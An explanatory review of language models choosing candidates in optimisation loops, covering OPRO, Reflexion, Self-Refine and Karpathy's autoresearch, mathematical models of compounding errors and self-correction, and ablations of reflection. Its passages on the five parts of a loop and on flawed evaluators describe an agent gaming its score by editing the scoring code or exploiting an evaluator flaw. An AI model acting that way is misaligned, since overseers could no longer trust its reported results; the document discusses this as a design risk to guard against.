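# Language models as decision-makers in optimisation loops: reflection, feedback and compounding errors

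## How a language model runs an optimisation loop

An optimisation loop repeatedly proposes a candidate, scores it, and uses the result to choose the next one. For decades engineers have run these loops with numerical algorithms that choose each new candidate by a fixed rule. In the past few years researchers have instead used large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to choose the candidates. A candidate can be almost anything that can be written as text, such as an instruction for another model, a computer program, or the settings of a training run.

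A language model's weights, the numbers produced by its training, stay fixed while the loop runs, so information can pass from one round to the next only as text in the prompt. This makes the loops easy to build and fairly easy to inspect, but it leaves the source of any improvement unclear. Training has already given the model a good deal of knowledge about prompts, programs and training settings, and it can write a decent candidate without seeing any earlier rounds. If the best score rises over fifty rounds, the cause may be good use of the earlier rounds or just the number of attempts.

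### The five parts of a loop

The *proposer* is the language model that decides what to try next. The builder chooses the model, how many candidates it writes per round, and its temperature, which controls how random its output is. Some systems ask for a complete new candidate each time, while others ask for a patch. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) required agents to name an exact block of code and its replacement, so that no agent could overwrite a whole file by accident. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models that run the whole search from models that work inside a conventional algorithm, which keeps control and calls on the model for tasks such as varying an existing solution. In other systems, the model selects or writes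 the algorithm.

The *evaluator* is whatever scores a candidate: a test suite, a training run, a simulator, a live experiment or a model acting as judge. *External feedback* comes from outside the model, so it includes test results but not the model's opinion of its own work. The evaluator can return more than a score. For example, one task in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) limits the finished product to 16 megabytes, and every trial also returns its status, the product's exact size in bytes and the time each phase took. An agent can then tell a bad idea from a good one whose product was slightly too large.

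The builder must also decide what the proposer may edit. An agent that can edit the scoring code could raise its score by doing so. This would be an *evaluator exploit*, a candidate that scores well through a flaw in the evaluator without doing the intended task. Under the task rules in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), the agent may therefore edit only a single training script, not the data, the time limit or the scoring function. An experiment that crashes or runs over time counts as failed unless the agent can quickly fix an obvious bug.

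The *trial history* is the record of past candidates and scores that the proposer can read. It may hold every trial or only the best ones, and it may include or omit failures. *ATTUNE* (2026), a system for speeding up the training of language models, keeps a ledger and never deletes rows from it. Each row describes one run, including its settings, diagnosis, verdict and processor-hours used, and a new session can resume the work from the ledger alone.

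*Reflection* is text in which the model diagnoses past outcomes and states a lesson or a new strategy, which then goes into later prompts. Many loops don't use it. Anyone building a loop that does has to decide when the model writes a lesson, how many lessons to keep, and whether anybody checks them. *ATTUNE* uses an unusually cautious process in which the agent records each lesson with the evidence and the workload behind it, and a lesson joins the permanent catalogue only after manual review.

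The *acceptance rule* decides whether a candidate replaces the *incumbent*, the best candidate accepted so far. Greedy acceptance keeps anything that scores higher. For a training script P and a validation loss L, where lower is better, Shen and colleagues write the rule as follows: accept the change ΔP if and only if

L(P + ΔP) < L(P).

The rule is easy to automate, but it rejects any change that would improve the score only in combination with a later one. If scores vary randomly between runs, it will also sometimes keep a candidate that scored well by chance.

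### OPRO: a sorted list of past attempts

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang et al., 2023) introduced a loop called OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), used mainly to find a short instruction that makes a language model answer more questions correctly. One model proposes instructions. A second model, the scorer, answers a sample of questions with each instruction, and the percentage it gets right is that instruction's score.

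The proposer's prompt begins with a list of earlier instructions and their scores, ordered from worst to best. In the published example for school mathematics, "Let's figure it out!" scored 61 and "Let's solve the problem." scored 63. Next come a few sample questions with their answers, with a marker showing where the new instruction will go. The prompt ends with a request for a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible. It includes no explanation of why one instruction beat another, and the model writes no reflection, so the model has to work out from the list what the better instructions have in common.

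At each step the loop sends this prompt eight times, scores the instructions the model returns and adds them to the list. The next prompt shows only the best 20. This cut-off is a lenient acceptance rule, because a new instruction only has to beat the twentieth entry. Yang and colleagues got faster progress and better final results when the best entries came last than when they came first or the order was random. They suspect that the text nearest the end of a prompt influences the model most. At low temperatures the search often stayed on the same instruction for tens of steps, and at high temperatures the model more often ignored the list.

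The original results date from 2023, and stronger models have since replaced the ones used. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, the loop scored candidates on 3.5% of the training questions. These formed its *selection set*, the examples used to decide which candidate to keep. The team then tested the best candidates on a *held-out set* that the loop had never used. With Google's PaLM 2-L as the scorer, the best instruction was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." It reached 80.2%, against 71.8% for the well-known human-written prompt "Let's think step by step." and 34.0% for no instruction. On Big-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, the instructions that OPRO found beat the same human-written prompt by more than five points on 19 tasks. Across the experiments, accuracy on the training questions was often 5% to 20% higher than on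 the test questions, so scores inside the loop often overstated how well the instructions worked on new questions.

Prompts are hard to search over because small changes in wording can change the score a lot. On the GSM8K test, "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", which roughly combines the two, scored 49.4%.

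Yang and colleagues also tried OPRO on two textbook problems where the right answer is known. In the first, the model had to find the slope and intercept of a line from past guesses and their errors. GPT-4 was the best of the three models at continuing a trend. For example, if the error fell as the guesses moved from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), it tended to propose (8, 4). The second was the travelling salesman problem, where the model had to find the shortest round trip through a set of points. With 10 points, all three models found the best route every time. With 50, GPT-4's routes were on average 11.0% longer than the best one and GPT-3.5-turbo's were 133% longer, while those from a simple hand-written heuristic were 9.8% longer. The team said they did not expect to beat specialised solvers.

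One check tested whether the history of past attempts helps. The proposer wrote 50 instructions in a single step, from a prompt that kept the sample questions and the closing request but replaced the history with only the starting instruction and its score. On GSM8K, none of the 50 beat the starting instruction, which scored 60.8% on the test questions. The full loop found an instruction that scored 76.3% by its fifth step, after at most 40 candidates. On a second task, about sports, the gap was smaller, with 84.5% for the full loop and 80.0% for the single step. This is evidence that feedback helped, but it covers only two tasks and one proposer, and later experiments test the point more directly.

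### Reflexion and Self-Refine: lessons in words

Whereas OPRO passes on numbers, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) passes on explanations. Its loop is for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps. When an agent fails after thirty actions, a score doesn't show which action was wrong. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and *Reflexion* gives it to a language model to solve in prose.

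An actor attempts the task and an evaluator judges the attempt. If the attempt fails, a reflection model reads the full record and the verdict, then writes a short lesson on what went wrong and what to do instead. The loop stores the lesson, resets the task, and lets the actor try again with the stored lessons in its prompt. The memory usually holds only one to three lessons, so old ones drop out. The evaluator differs from task to task. For factual questions, it compares the answer with the correct one. For programming, a model writes up to six tests of its own. In AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, a simple rule triggers a reflection once the actor has taken more than 30 actions or has got the same response to the same action more than three times in a row.

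One AlfWorld example shows what a stored lesson looks like. The agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It finds a mug on desk 1, where the lamp also is, but then goes to desk 2, wrongly concludes that it has found a lamp there, and tries twice to switch it on. In its reflection, the agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second attempt it goes to desk 1, picks up the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds. Shinn and colleagues attribute the failure to the order of the search. The order seems irrelevant, since both objects were on the same desk and the successful attempt again picked up the mug first. So the diagnosis was probably wrong, and the lesson helped because it included the lamp's location.

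The first results were strong. With a GPT-3 model, the Reflexion agent completed 130 of 134 AlfWorld tasks over 12 rounds of trials, while an agent that retried without lessons from earlier attempts stopped improving after six or seven. On HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, Reflexion with GPT-4 solved 91.0%, against 80.1% for GPT-4 in a single attempt. But on MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion scored 77.1%, below GPT-4's 80.1%. Shinn and colleagues attributed the loss to the evaluator, because the loop stops once a program passes the model's own tests, and 16.3% of the MBPP programs that passed were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, they stopped after four trials because the agent was not improving and its reflections were not helping. Later experiments remove or alter the reflection step to measure how much of the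 gain it accounts for.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) removed the outside evaluator. A single model writes a draft, criticises it and revises it, with all earlier drafts and comments in the prompt. The cycle runs up to four times, stopping early if the criticism contains a signal to stop. The basic algorithm has no acceptance rule, so it returns the last draft even if an earlier one was better.

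Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, Self-Refine raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average. The gains were largest where quality is a matter of preference, with GPT-4's score for dialogue responses rising from 25.4% to 74.6%. Most of the improvement came early. On the task of writing a sentence containing 20 to 30 given concepts, the average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one revision, 46.7 after two and 49.7 after three. Mathematics scores hardly changed, with GPT-4 going from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5 staying at 64.1%. This was because ChatGPT's comment on its own solution was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain in mathematics rose above five points. Han, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, count the use of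 one model to both generate and monitor among the structural causes of failure in self-improving systems.

### Autoresearch: edit, train, keep or revert

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a loop in which the agent cannot argue its way to a better score. It gives a coding agent such as Claude or Codex a small but complete program for training a language model, and leaves the agent to experiment overnight. The agent may change anything in the training script, which is about 630 lines long, from the architecture to the learning rate. It may not edit the file that prepares the data and computes the score. The human works on a third file, a page of plain-text instructions.

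*Karpathy's Autoresearch*, a software-design lesson, describes the cycle the agent is instructed to follow. The agent checks the current state of the code, edits the script to try an idea, commits the change to version control and trains the model for five minutes. It then reads the score from the output and adds a row to a results file. If the score improved, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. If not, it resets the code to the last version it kept. After a crash, it may attempt a repair, or log the failure and move on. The cycle has no separate reflection step. The time limit allows about 12 experiments an hour and means that large, slow models and small, fast ones are compared after equal training time.

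The score is *validation bits per byte*, or val_bpb, and lower is better. It measures how well the trained model predicts text that it did not train on. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, add these up over the validation text, divide by the length of that text in bytes, and divide by ln 2 to convert to bits:

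val_bpb = −Σ ln p(token) / (number of bytes × ln 2).

A score of 1.0 means the model's predictions would let a compression program store the text at one bit per byte. Counting bytes instead of tokens allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens of different sizes.

Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces the first chart that Karpathy published with the code. The agent kept 15 of the 83 experiments shown. One early success halved the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update of its weights, so more updates fitted into the five minutes. Others adjusted learning rates, which set the size of those updates. In session logs from the same days, one run of 89 experiments lowered val_bpb from 0.9979 to 0.9773, according to *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*. Another run, of 126 experiments, reached 0.9697 according to VentureBeat,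 an improvement of just under 3%.

Karpathy then left the agent running for two days. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports 700 experiments and 20 useful changes. Applied together to a larger model, the 20 changes cut the time needed to train it to the level of OpenAI's old GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This is stronger evidence than the falling val_bpb, because a gain that carries over to a different model is harder to attribute to the quirks of one test. Every experiment was scored on the same validation text, and one user asked Karpathy whether so many trials would "spoil" it.

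Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the older practice of tuning machine-learning systems by automated search. He answered that earlier methods were far weaker, because in autoresearch a language model writes arbitrary code while "learning from previous experiments". The weekend's results did not test whether the agent learned this way, since an agent that forgot every experiment could also find 20 good changes in 700. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compares autoresearch with the standard tuning algorithms.

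### What the model controls

In all these designs, the model chooses the next candidate and a human has fixed nearly everything else. A builder can also let the model set the search strategy, for instance by deciding which settings to leave unchanged for a while, or let it rewrite the search procedure itself. That procedure is part of the model's *harness*, the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn a model into an agent.

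Qu and Lu (2026), in *Bilevel Autoresearch*, built a version of autoresearch in which they could switch each kind of control on or off. In the plain loop, the model proposes new values for some settings with a one-sentence hypothesis, and greedy acceptance determines whether to keep them. With control of strategy, the model also reviews the full record every five rounds. It can freeze a setting after three or more proposals that brought no gain, unfreeze a setting, and write a line of guidance for later rounds. With control of procedure, the model reads the loop's source code, surveys ideas from other fields of optimisation, picks one that addresses the faults it sees in the record, and writes the code to install it. If the new code fails to load, the system restores the old version.

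All versions used the same DeepSeek model and ran for 30 rounds, with three repeats each. The plain loop lowered val_bpb by 0.009 on average. Adding control of strategy lowered it by 0.006, no better than the plain loop, while adding control of procedure as well lowered it by 0.045. Qu and Lu argue that the plain loop kept returning to the same few ideas and that the new code forced it to look elsewhere. The evidence is suggestive but thin. One of the three runs with full control gained only 0.011, and the untouched training script's scores ranged from 1.094 to 1.114 across repeats, a spread about twice the plain loop's average gain.

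### A wrong lesson, round by round

The following example is invented, and its numbers serve only to show the mechanism. A loop tunes the training of a small image classifier. The score is accuracy on a validation set, higher is better, and the loop uses greedy acceptance with a one-line reflection after each trial. Every trial makes the same number of passes over the training data. The prompt for round one reads:

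> Raise validation accuracy. You may change the learning rate and the batch size. Trials: learning rate 0.001, batch size 64, accuracy 80%. Lessons: none. Propose the next setting.

The model doubles the learning rate to 0.002. Accuracy rises to 83%, the loop keeps the change, and the model writes its first lesson. The prompt for round two reads:

> Raise validation accuracy. You may change the learning rate and the batch size. With a batch size of 64, a learning rate of 0.001 gave 80% accuracy and 0.002 gave 83%. The lesson from these trials is that a higher learning rate helps. Propose the next setting.

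The model proposes 0.004 and accuracy reaches 85%. So far the lesson is sound, because only one thing has changed at a time. Round three begins with this prompt:

> Raise validation accuracy. You may change the learning rate and the batch size. Trials: with batch size 64, a learning rate of 0.001 gave 80%, 0.002 gave 83% and 0.004 gave 85%. Lessons: a higher learning rate helps; 0.004 is the best so far. Propose the next setting.

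This time the model raises the learning rate to 0.006 and, in the same proposal, the batch size to 512. Accuracy drops to 79%. The larger batch is to blame: with the same number of passes over the data, it leaves the classifier an eighth as many updates. At a batch size of 64, a learning rate of 0.006 would have scored 87%. But both earlier lessons were about the learning rate, and the reflection stays on that subject. Round four begins:

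> Raise validation accuracy. You may change the learning rate and the batch size. Trials: 0.001, batch 64, 80%; 0.002, batch 64, 83%; 0.004, batch 64, 85%; 0.006, batch 512, 79%. Lessons: learning rates above 0.004 hurt accuracy; stay at or below 0.004. Propose the next setting.

The model tries 0.003 and gets 84%. The loop correctly rejects it, since the incumbent is still the best setting tried. The next proposals will probably fall in the same narrow band, because the lesson rules out the region where the better setting lies. A model that follows the lesson will never run the trial that could refute it. The mistaken lesson is a *compounding error*, a mistake in one round that makes later rounds worse than they would otherwise have been.

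The prompt for round four still shows that the failed trial is the only one with a batch size of 512, so a careful reader would try 0.006 again at a batch size of 64. If the loop trimmed its list to the three best trials, the way OPRO trims its own, the prompt would still include the lesson but not the failed trial it was based on.

Suppose the same model had received only the task and the starting setting in round four. It would not have known about the climb from 80% to 85%, and would have had no reason to stop at 0.004. Does seeing earlier results make the next proposal better than a fresh attempt?

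## What mathematical models predict about repeated revision

Experiments are needed to show whether earlier results improve the next proposal, but simple probability models can show what a loop needs in order to improve and how much one mistake can harm later rounds. Both depend mostly on what happens to a mistake after it occurs.

### When nothing repairs a mistake

Suppose a task takes n steps, all of them must be right, and each goes wrong with probability e whatever happened before. The whole task then succeeds with probability

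(1 − e)^n.

At a 1% error rate per step, the success rate falls below one half by step 69 and to about 37% by step 100. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that the probability of success never exceeds exp(−en), where e is the error rate and n is the number of steps. When errors are rare, the success rate therefore depends mainly on the product of the two. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that small gains in accuracy can therefore greatly increase the number of steps a model can complete reliably. At a 0.1% error rate, the success rate stays above one half until step 693.

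Real agents can do worse or better than the formula predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of increasing length. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks, so the formula predicts 33.0% on tasks about four times as long. The model managed only 22.2%, probably because an agent with a wrong idea tends to stick with it. But the average over all ten models fell only from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the formula predicts a fall to 34%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that decay can be slow because long outputs depend on a few key decisions. If only 10 of the 100 steps in the example could ruin the task, the success rate would be 90%.

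An optimisation loop does not need every step to be right. Most experiments in Karpathy's autoresearch brought no improvement, but they lost little but time. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) use a slightly richer model in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* to show how much recovery matters. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If errors are never undone, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a run with an error also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive. These rates are illustrative, not measured.

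The other assumption, that rounds are independent, is also doubtful. The proposer's input includes its own history, so a mistake in one round can change the probability of a mistake in the next.

### When a mistake leads somewhere unfamiliar

Researchers encountered compounding errors earlier in imitation learning, which trains a program, called a policy, to copy an expert's decisions. A policy that learns to drive from recordings of a good driver sees few examples of a car at the edge of the road, so if it drifts there, it is more likely to make another mistake. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total error can grow with the square of the number of steps.

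Let ε be the policy's error rate in the situations the expert meets, and T the number of steps. There are T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability ε, and in the worst case that mistake spoils all the steps that remain. The extra cost is therefore at most

T²ε.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes in one bad case, a sequence in which each output depends on the one before. With a 1% error rate, the formula gives about 9 mistakes in 50 steps and 29 in 100. If the errors were independent, the expected number would be one in 100 steps.

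The bound improves if ε is the error rate in the situations that the policy reaches by itself. The extra cost is then at most

uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always recover at a cost of 3, then 100 steps at a 1% error rate add at most 3. If some mistakes are beyond repair, u can be as large as T, and the square returns. To train such a policy, Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger. It lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the learner reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains again.

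For a language model agent, the situation includes the text it has already written. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents in training drifted further from the expert's situations as a run went on. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole interaction history as the state and uses a DAgger-style method to train two small models to fix software bugs. The models solved 27.3% and 29.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, beating the best rival training method by 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points. So language models seem to have the same problem, in that an early mistake can leave an agent with a history it handles badly.

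The formulas carry over less well. The quadratic growth in error is a worst case, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) notes that ordinary next-token training can avoid the amplification entirely if the model can represent the true distribution of its data. Both bounds also measure the policy against an expert, but an optimisation loop usually has no expert to copy, and an unusual proposal may set a new record. A loop with fixed weights also cannot use DAgger's remedy, so its builder can only control what the model sees. Reverting to the incumbent removes a bad edit from the program, but the failed trial, and any lesson the model drew from it, may stay in the prompt.

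### When a revision can fix or spoil

Now suppose that a model revises its answer repeatedly, with no outside check, and each new answer replaces the old one. A revision fixes a wrong answer with probability a and spoils a right one with probability b. If a share p of the answers is right, the share after one more round is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

The gains and losses cancel when accuracy p equals a/(a + b), and if a + b < 1, accuracy moves steadily towards that value from either side. If the reviser fixes 20% of wrong answers (a = 0.2) and spoils 10% of right ones (b = 0.1), the limit is 67%. An answerer that starts at 80% falls to 76% after one revision and 73% after two, while one that starts at 50% rises to 55% and then 58.5%. Revision harms the better answerer, even though the reviser is twice as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, because that answerer starts with four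 times as many right answers as wrong ones.

The better the starting point, the harder it is for revision to pay. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, puts the break-even point at

a = b × p/(1 − p).

At 75% accuracy, a revision step must be at least three times as likely to fix a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one, or accuracy falls. At 95% it must be at least 19 times as likely, so a step that spoils more than one in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one.

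These rates depend on the whole procedure, not just the model. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a Mistral model's worked solution to each of 500 arithmetic problems and had it solve them again. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, arrived at the same model and tested it. In the notation used here, their formula for accuracy after t rounds is

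p_t = L − (1 − a − b)^t × (L − p_0), with L = a/(a + b).

The researchers estimated the two rates from a single round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over the next few rounds. The predictions closely matched measured accuracy over five rounds for a selection of model-dataset pairs drawn from eight models and eight datasets. When the researchers set Llama3-8B's initial accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, its accuracy converged on the same final level each time. On GSM8K, asking "Are you sure?" made the model abandon right answers, and accuracy fell towards its limit, as the formula allows.

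The fit is good evidence for the two-state model, but only in a narrow set-up where the language model saw just its latest answer and received no outside feedback. An optimisation loop that keeps a trial history or runs a test suite doesn't meet those conditions. Even without a history, the two-state model can fail for individual problems. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) studied repeated bug-fixing with no randomness in the language model's output. Under that setting, once a program recurs, the same sequence of revisions repeats, and some loops alternated forever between a correct program and an incorrect one.

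Adding an unreliable evaluator makes it harder to see what is happening. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, write the share of answers that the evaluator accepts as

A = f + (1 − f − r)p,

where f is the chance that it accepts a wrong answer and r the chance that it rejects a right one. Take f = 0.2 and r = 0.1. At 80% true accuracy, the evaluator accepts 76% of answers. Suppose two rounds of revision lower accuracy to 73%, but the new mistakes are more plausible and f rises to 0.5. The evaluator now accepts 79%. Someone watching only the acceptance rate would conclude that revision was working.

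Wu and colleagues correctly object that the formula of Yang, Zhang and colleagues can't describe accuracy that rises to a peak and then declines. But their own equation for true accuracy is the same, so it also produces a peak only if the rates change between rounds. Either way, another revision is worth making only while the estimated chance that the current answer is right is below a/(a + b), where a is the chance that a revision corrects a wrong answer and b is the chance that it spoils a right one. In a stress test on GSM8K where repair did a great deal of damage, a stopping rule based on this comparison used an average of 0.72 rounds, and its final accuracy was 60.6 percentage points higher than that of a fixed five rounds.

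### When the loop keeps only improvements

If an evaluator recognises every right answer and the loop never revises one, b is zero and the limit becomes 100%. With a = 0.2, an answerer that starts at 80% reaches 93% after five rounds.

Optimisation usually has no final right answer, only better and worse scores, but the same protection applies. Suppose the evaluator is exact, meaning that it measures what the builder wants without error, and the loop keeps a candidate only if it beats the incumbent. The best score then cannot fall. If each try has an independent chance q of beating the incumbent, the chance of at least one improvement in n tries is

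1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each try independently has a probability q = 2% of improving on the best solution so far, 50 tries give a 64% chance of at least one improvement, even if the model learns nothing. History helps only if it raises q. If reading the record doubles q to 4%, the chance over 50 tries rises to 87%. If a misleading record cuts q to 0.5%, the chance falls to 22%, and the model would do better not to read it. q tends to fall as the best solution improves, so slower progress doesn't prove that the model has stopped learning.

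Published convergence theorems use the same reasoning. *On the Convergence of Large Language Model Optimizer for Black-Box Network Management* (2025) proves that a loop that always keeps its best past candidates will reach the optimum with probability one, provided that the model can get there from any starting point. The theorem does not limit how many iterations this takes, and the same guarantee holds for random sampling without feedback from a finite list of candidates.

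*SPLICE* (2026), a method for improving prompts, comes with a guarantee about speed. Let K be the number of minimum-sized improvements that separate the first prompt from a near-optimal one, and p the lowest chance that a round delivers such an improvement. Then

(2K + 8 ln(1/δ))/p

rounds are enough to get there with probability 1 − δ. For K = 10, p = 10% and 95% confidence, that is about 440 rounds, and doubling p halves the number. The theorem has to assume that p is above zero, which its creators say they cannot prove for a language model. If the assumption fails, the search stalls but doesn't go backwards.

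### Guarantees for feedback in words

None of these theorems explains why a history or a written comment would raise the chance of improvement. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a model in which an agent chooses an action and receives a comment in words, but never sees its score. The agent has a set of hypotheses about how the task works and uses the comments to rule some of them out.

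The *transfer eluder dimension* measures how hard it is to solve a problem using feedback on earlier attempts. Roughly, it is the length of the longest series of actions in which each one could still reveal something about the scores that feedback on the earlier ones had left open. For example, suppose a hidden solution has L steps, with S options for each step. If the feedback shows only whether the whole solution is right, the dimension is of order S^L. More informative feedback can make it exponentially smaller. The dimension is of order S × L if the feedback identifies the first wrong step, and of order L if it also corrects that step. With ten options and five steps, these are 100,000, 50 and 5.

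The guarantee has demanding conditions. The true hypothesis must be in the set. The agent must be able to work out how any action would score under any hypothesis, and to check reliably whether a hypothesis agrees with a comment. The feedback must also be unbiased, meaning that on average no other hypothesis fits the comments better than the true one.

Under these conditions, Xu and colleagues prove a bound for an algorithm called HELiX, which keeps every hypothesis that still fits the feedback. If one action is best under all of them, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it tries the action that looks best under the most optimistic hypothesis. Over T rounds, its total shortfall against always choosing the best action is at most proportional to T^(3/4) times the square root of the dimension, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on the average shortfall per round therefore shrinks slowly, and halving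 it takes 16 times as many rounds.

Unlike HELiX, most loops just put the history in a prompt and ask the model for the next action. Xu and colleagues compare this to picking one hypothesis that fits the history and acting on it. They conjecture that this approach lacks the guarantee proved for HELiX, because nothing makes the model explore. A version of HELiX built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat plain prompting at Battleship and Minesweeper, but it only approximates the algorithm in the proof. It relies on the model to propose varied hypotheses and score actions fairly, and Xu and colleagues say it is uncertain how well current models do this.

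In the earlier image classifier example, the proposer attributed a drop in accuracy to the learning rate, when the larger batch had caused it. HELiX would have kept the hypothesis that the larger batch was responsible, since no result contradicted it. It would have tested this hypothesis because it is the more optimistic of the two, implying that a learning rate of 0.006 could still set a record.

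### Errors that survive an exact keep-or-revert step

A keep-or-revert rule stops a bad candidate from replacing a good one, but it doesn't ensure that the next proposals will be good. A mistake can still compound by making later rounds less productive.

Repeated revision can narrow the search. Greedy acceptance does this by rejecting changes that improve the score only in combination, and the proposer may also favour certain changes. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) notes that language models asked to vary programs repeatedly seem to push them towards particular structures. When the search narrows, the best score stops improving, just as it would if the loop had found the optimum.

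When the evaluator is flawed, keep-or-revert preserves its errors. Suppose the best legitimate candidate scores 85 and a candidate that exploits a flaw in the evaluator scores 99. The loop keeps the exploit and then rejects every legitimate candidate that scores below 99, including real improvements. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses a milder version of this problem, in which random noise in the scores favours lucky candidates.

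False lessons persist because the acceptance rule tests only the candidates. The loop can revert the program but leave the mistaken diagnosis in the prompt, where it lowers q in every later round. One remedy is to test the lessons too. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) presents a method that checks each lesson drawn from feedback before relying on it. On a film recommendation task with at most 20 scored attempts, the method succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 42% for the best of the prompting methods it was tested against. It also handled deliberately corrupted lessons better than a method that only accumulated lessons, as long as it could reliably detect which ones were false.

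## Experiments that remove or change the reflection step

Researchers test whether reflection helps by running an *ablation*, which compares the same loop with and without the reflection step. This comparison rarely isolates the effect of reflection. Removing the step also removes a model call, so the shortened loop does less computation. It may also remove information, because the model that writes the reflection often receives a log or an image that the proposer does not.

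Researchers also use "reflection" for four different tasks: diagnosing a failure from a record of what happened, judging the model's own answer without outside evidence, redirecting a stalled search, and summarising many trials. Diagnosis has the best support, mainly where it brings new information into the loop. Self-judgement helps when an answer is easy to check, but otherwise it often does harm. Redirecting a stalled search has produced some very large effects, but in very few runs. The evidence on summaries is mixed.

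### The first ablations

Shinn and colleagues removed parts of Reflexion one at a time and tested it on the 50 hardest problems in a Rust version of HumanEval. GPT-4 alone solved 60% of them, and the full loop, with tests and reflections, solved 68%. When the agent ran tests but wrote no explanation of the failures, it also solved 60%. When it wrote reflections but ran no tests, it solved 52%. Without tests, the agent had no way to check whether its program already worked, so it kept editing and broke correct programs.

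Each of these differences is only four problems. The version without reflections could still use the failed tests, so it lost one model call per round but little information. The result suggests that explaining a failure before fixing it helps, provided that something outside the model has confirmed the failure.

ReEvo (2024) added reflection to evolutionary search, in which a loop keeps a population of programs and derives new ones from the better performers. The model compares programs in short-term reflections and collects the resulting hints in long-term reflections. Both guide the code it writes next.

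In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested models that reviewed their own reasoning without any outside signal. On GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 lost about one point on the same problems, but on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one round cut its accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. On GSM8K, the models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. The reviewing models did worse than the baseline despite using more computation, the usual confound, which here favours reflection.

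Some earlier studies that reported successful self-correction used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5% on GSM8K and GPT-3.5's rose to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. A loop that revises only wrong answers cannot make a right answer wrong, and on a multiple-choice test even guessing at random among the remaining options would raise the score. Much of the gain therefore came from the answer key, which isn't available when the model is in use.

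### Judging one's own answer with newer models

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, let five newer models revise their answers without outside feedback. Pooled over the five models, revision raised scores on every benchmark. By far the largest gains came on satisfiability problems, where the task is to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Such values are hard to find but simple to check. Mistral Large went from 34.6% to 65.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6%, and on average revision removed about two thirds of the errors.

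The experiment compared one answer with an answer plus a revision. It did not test using the extra model calls for a fresh attempt, so a second try may account for part of the gain. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because a model that started again would be likely to fail some of the problems it had already solved, and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed none of those after revising. The model could check its work reliably because the formula contains the conditions a correct answer must satisfy.

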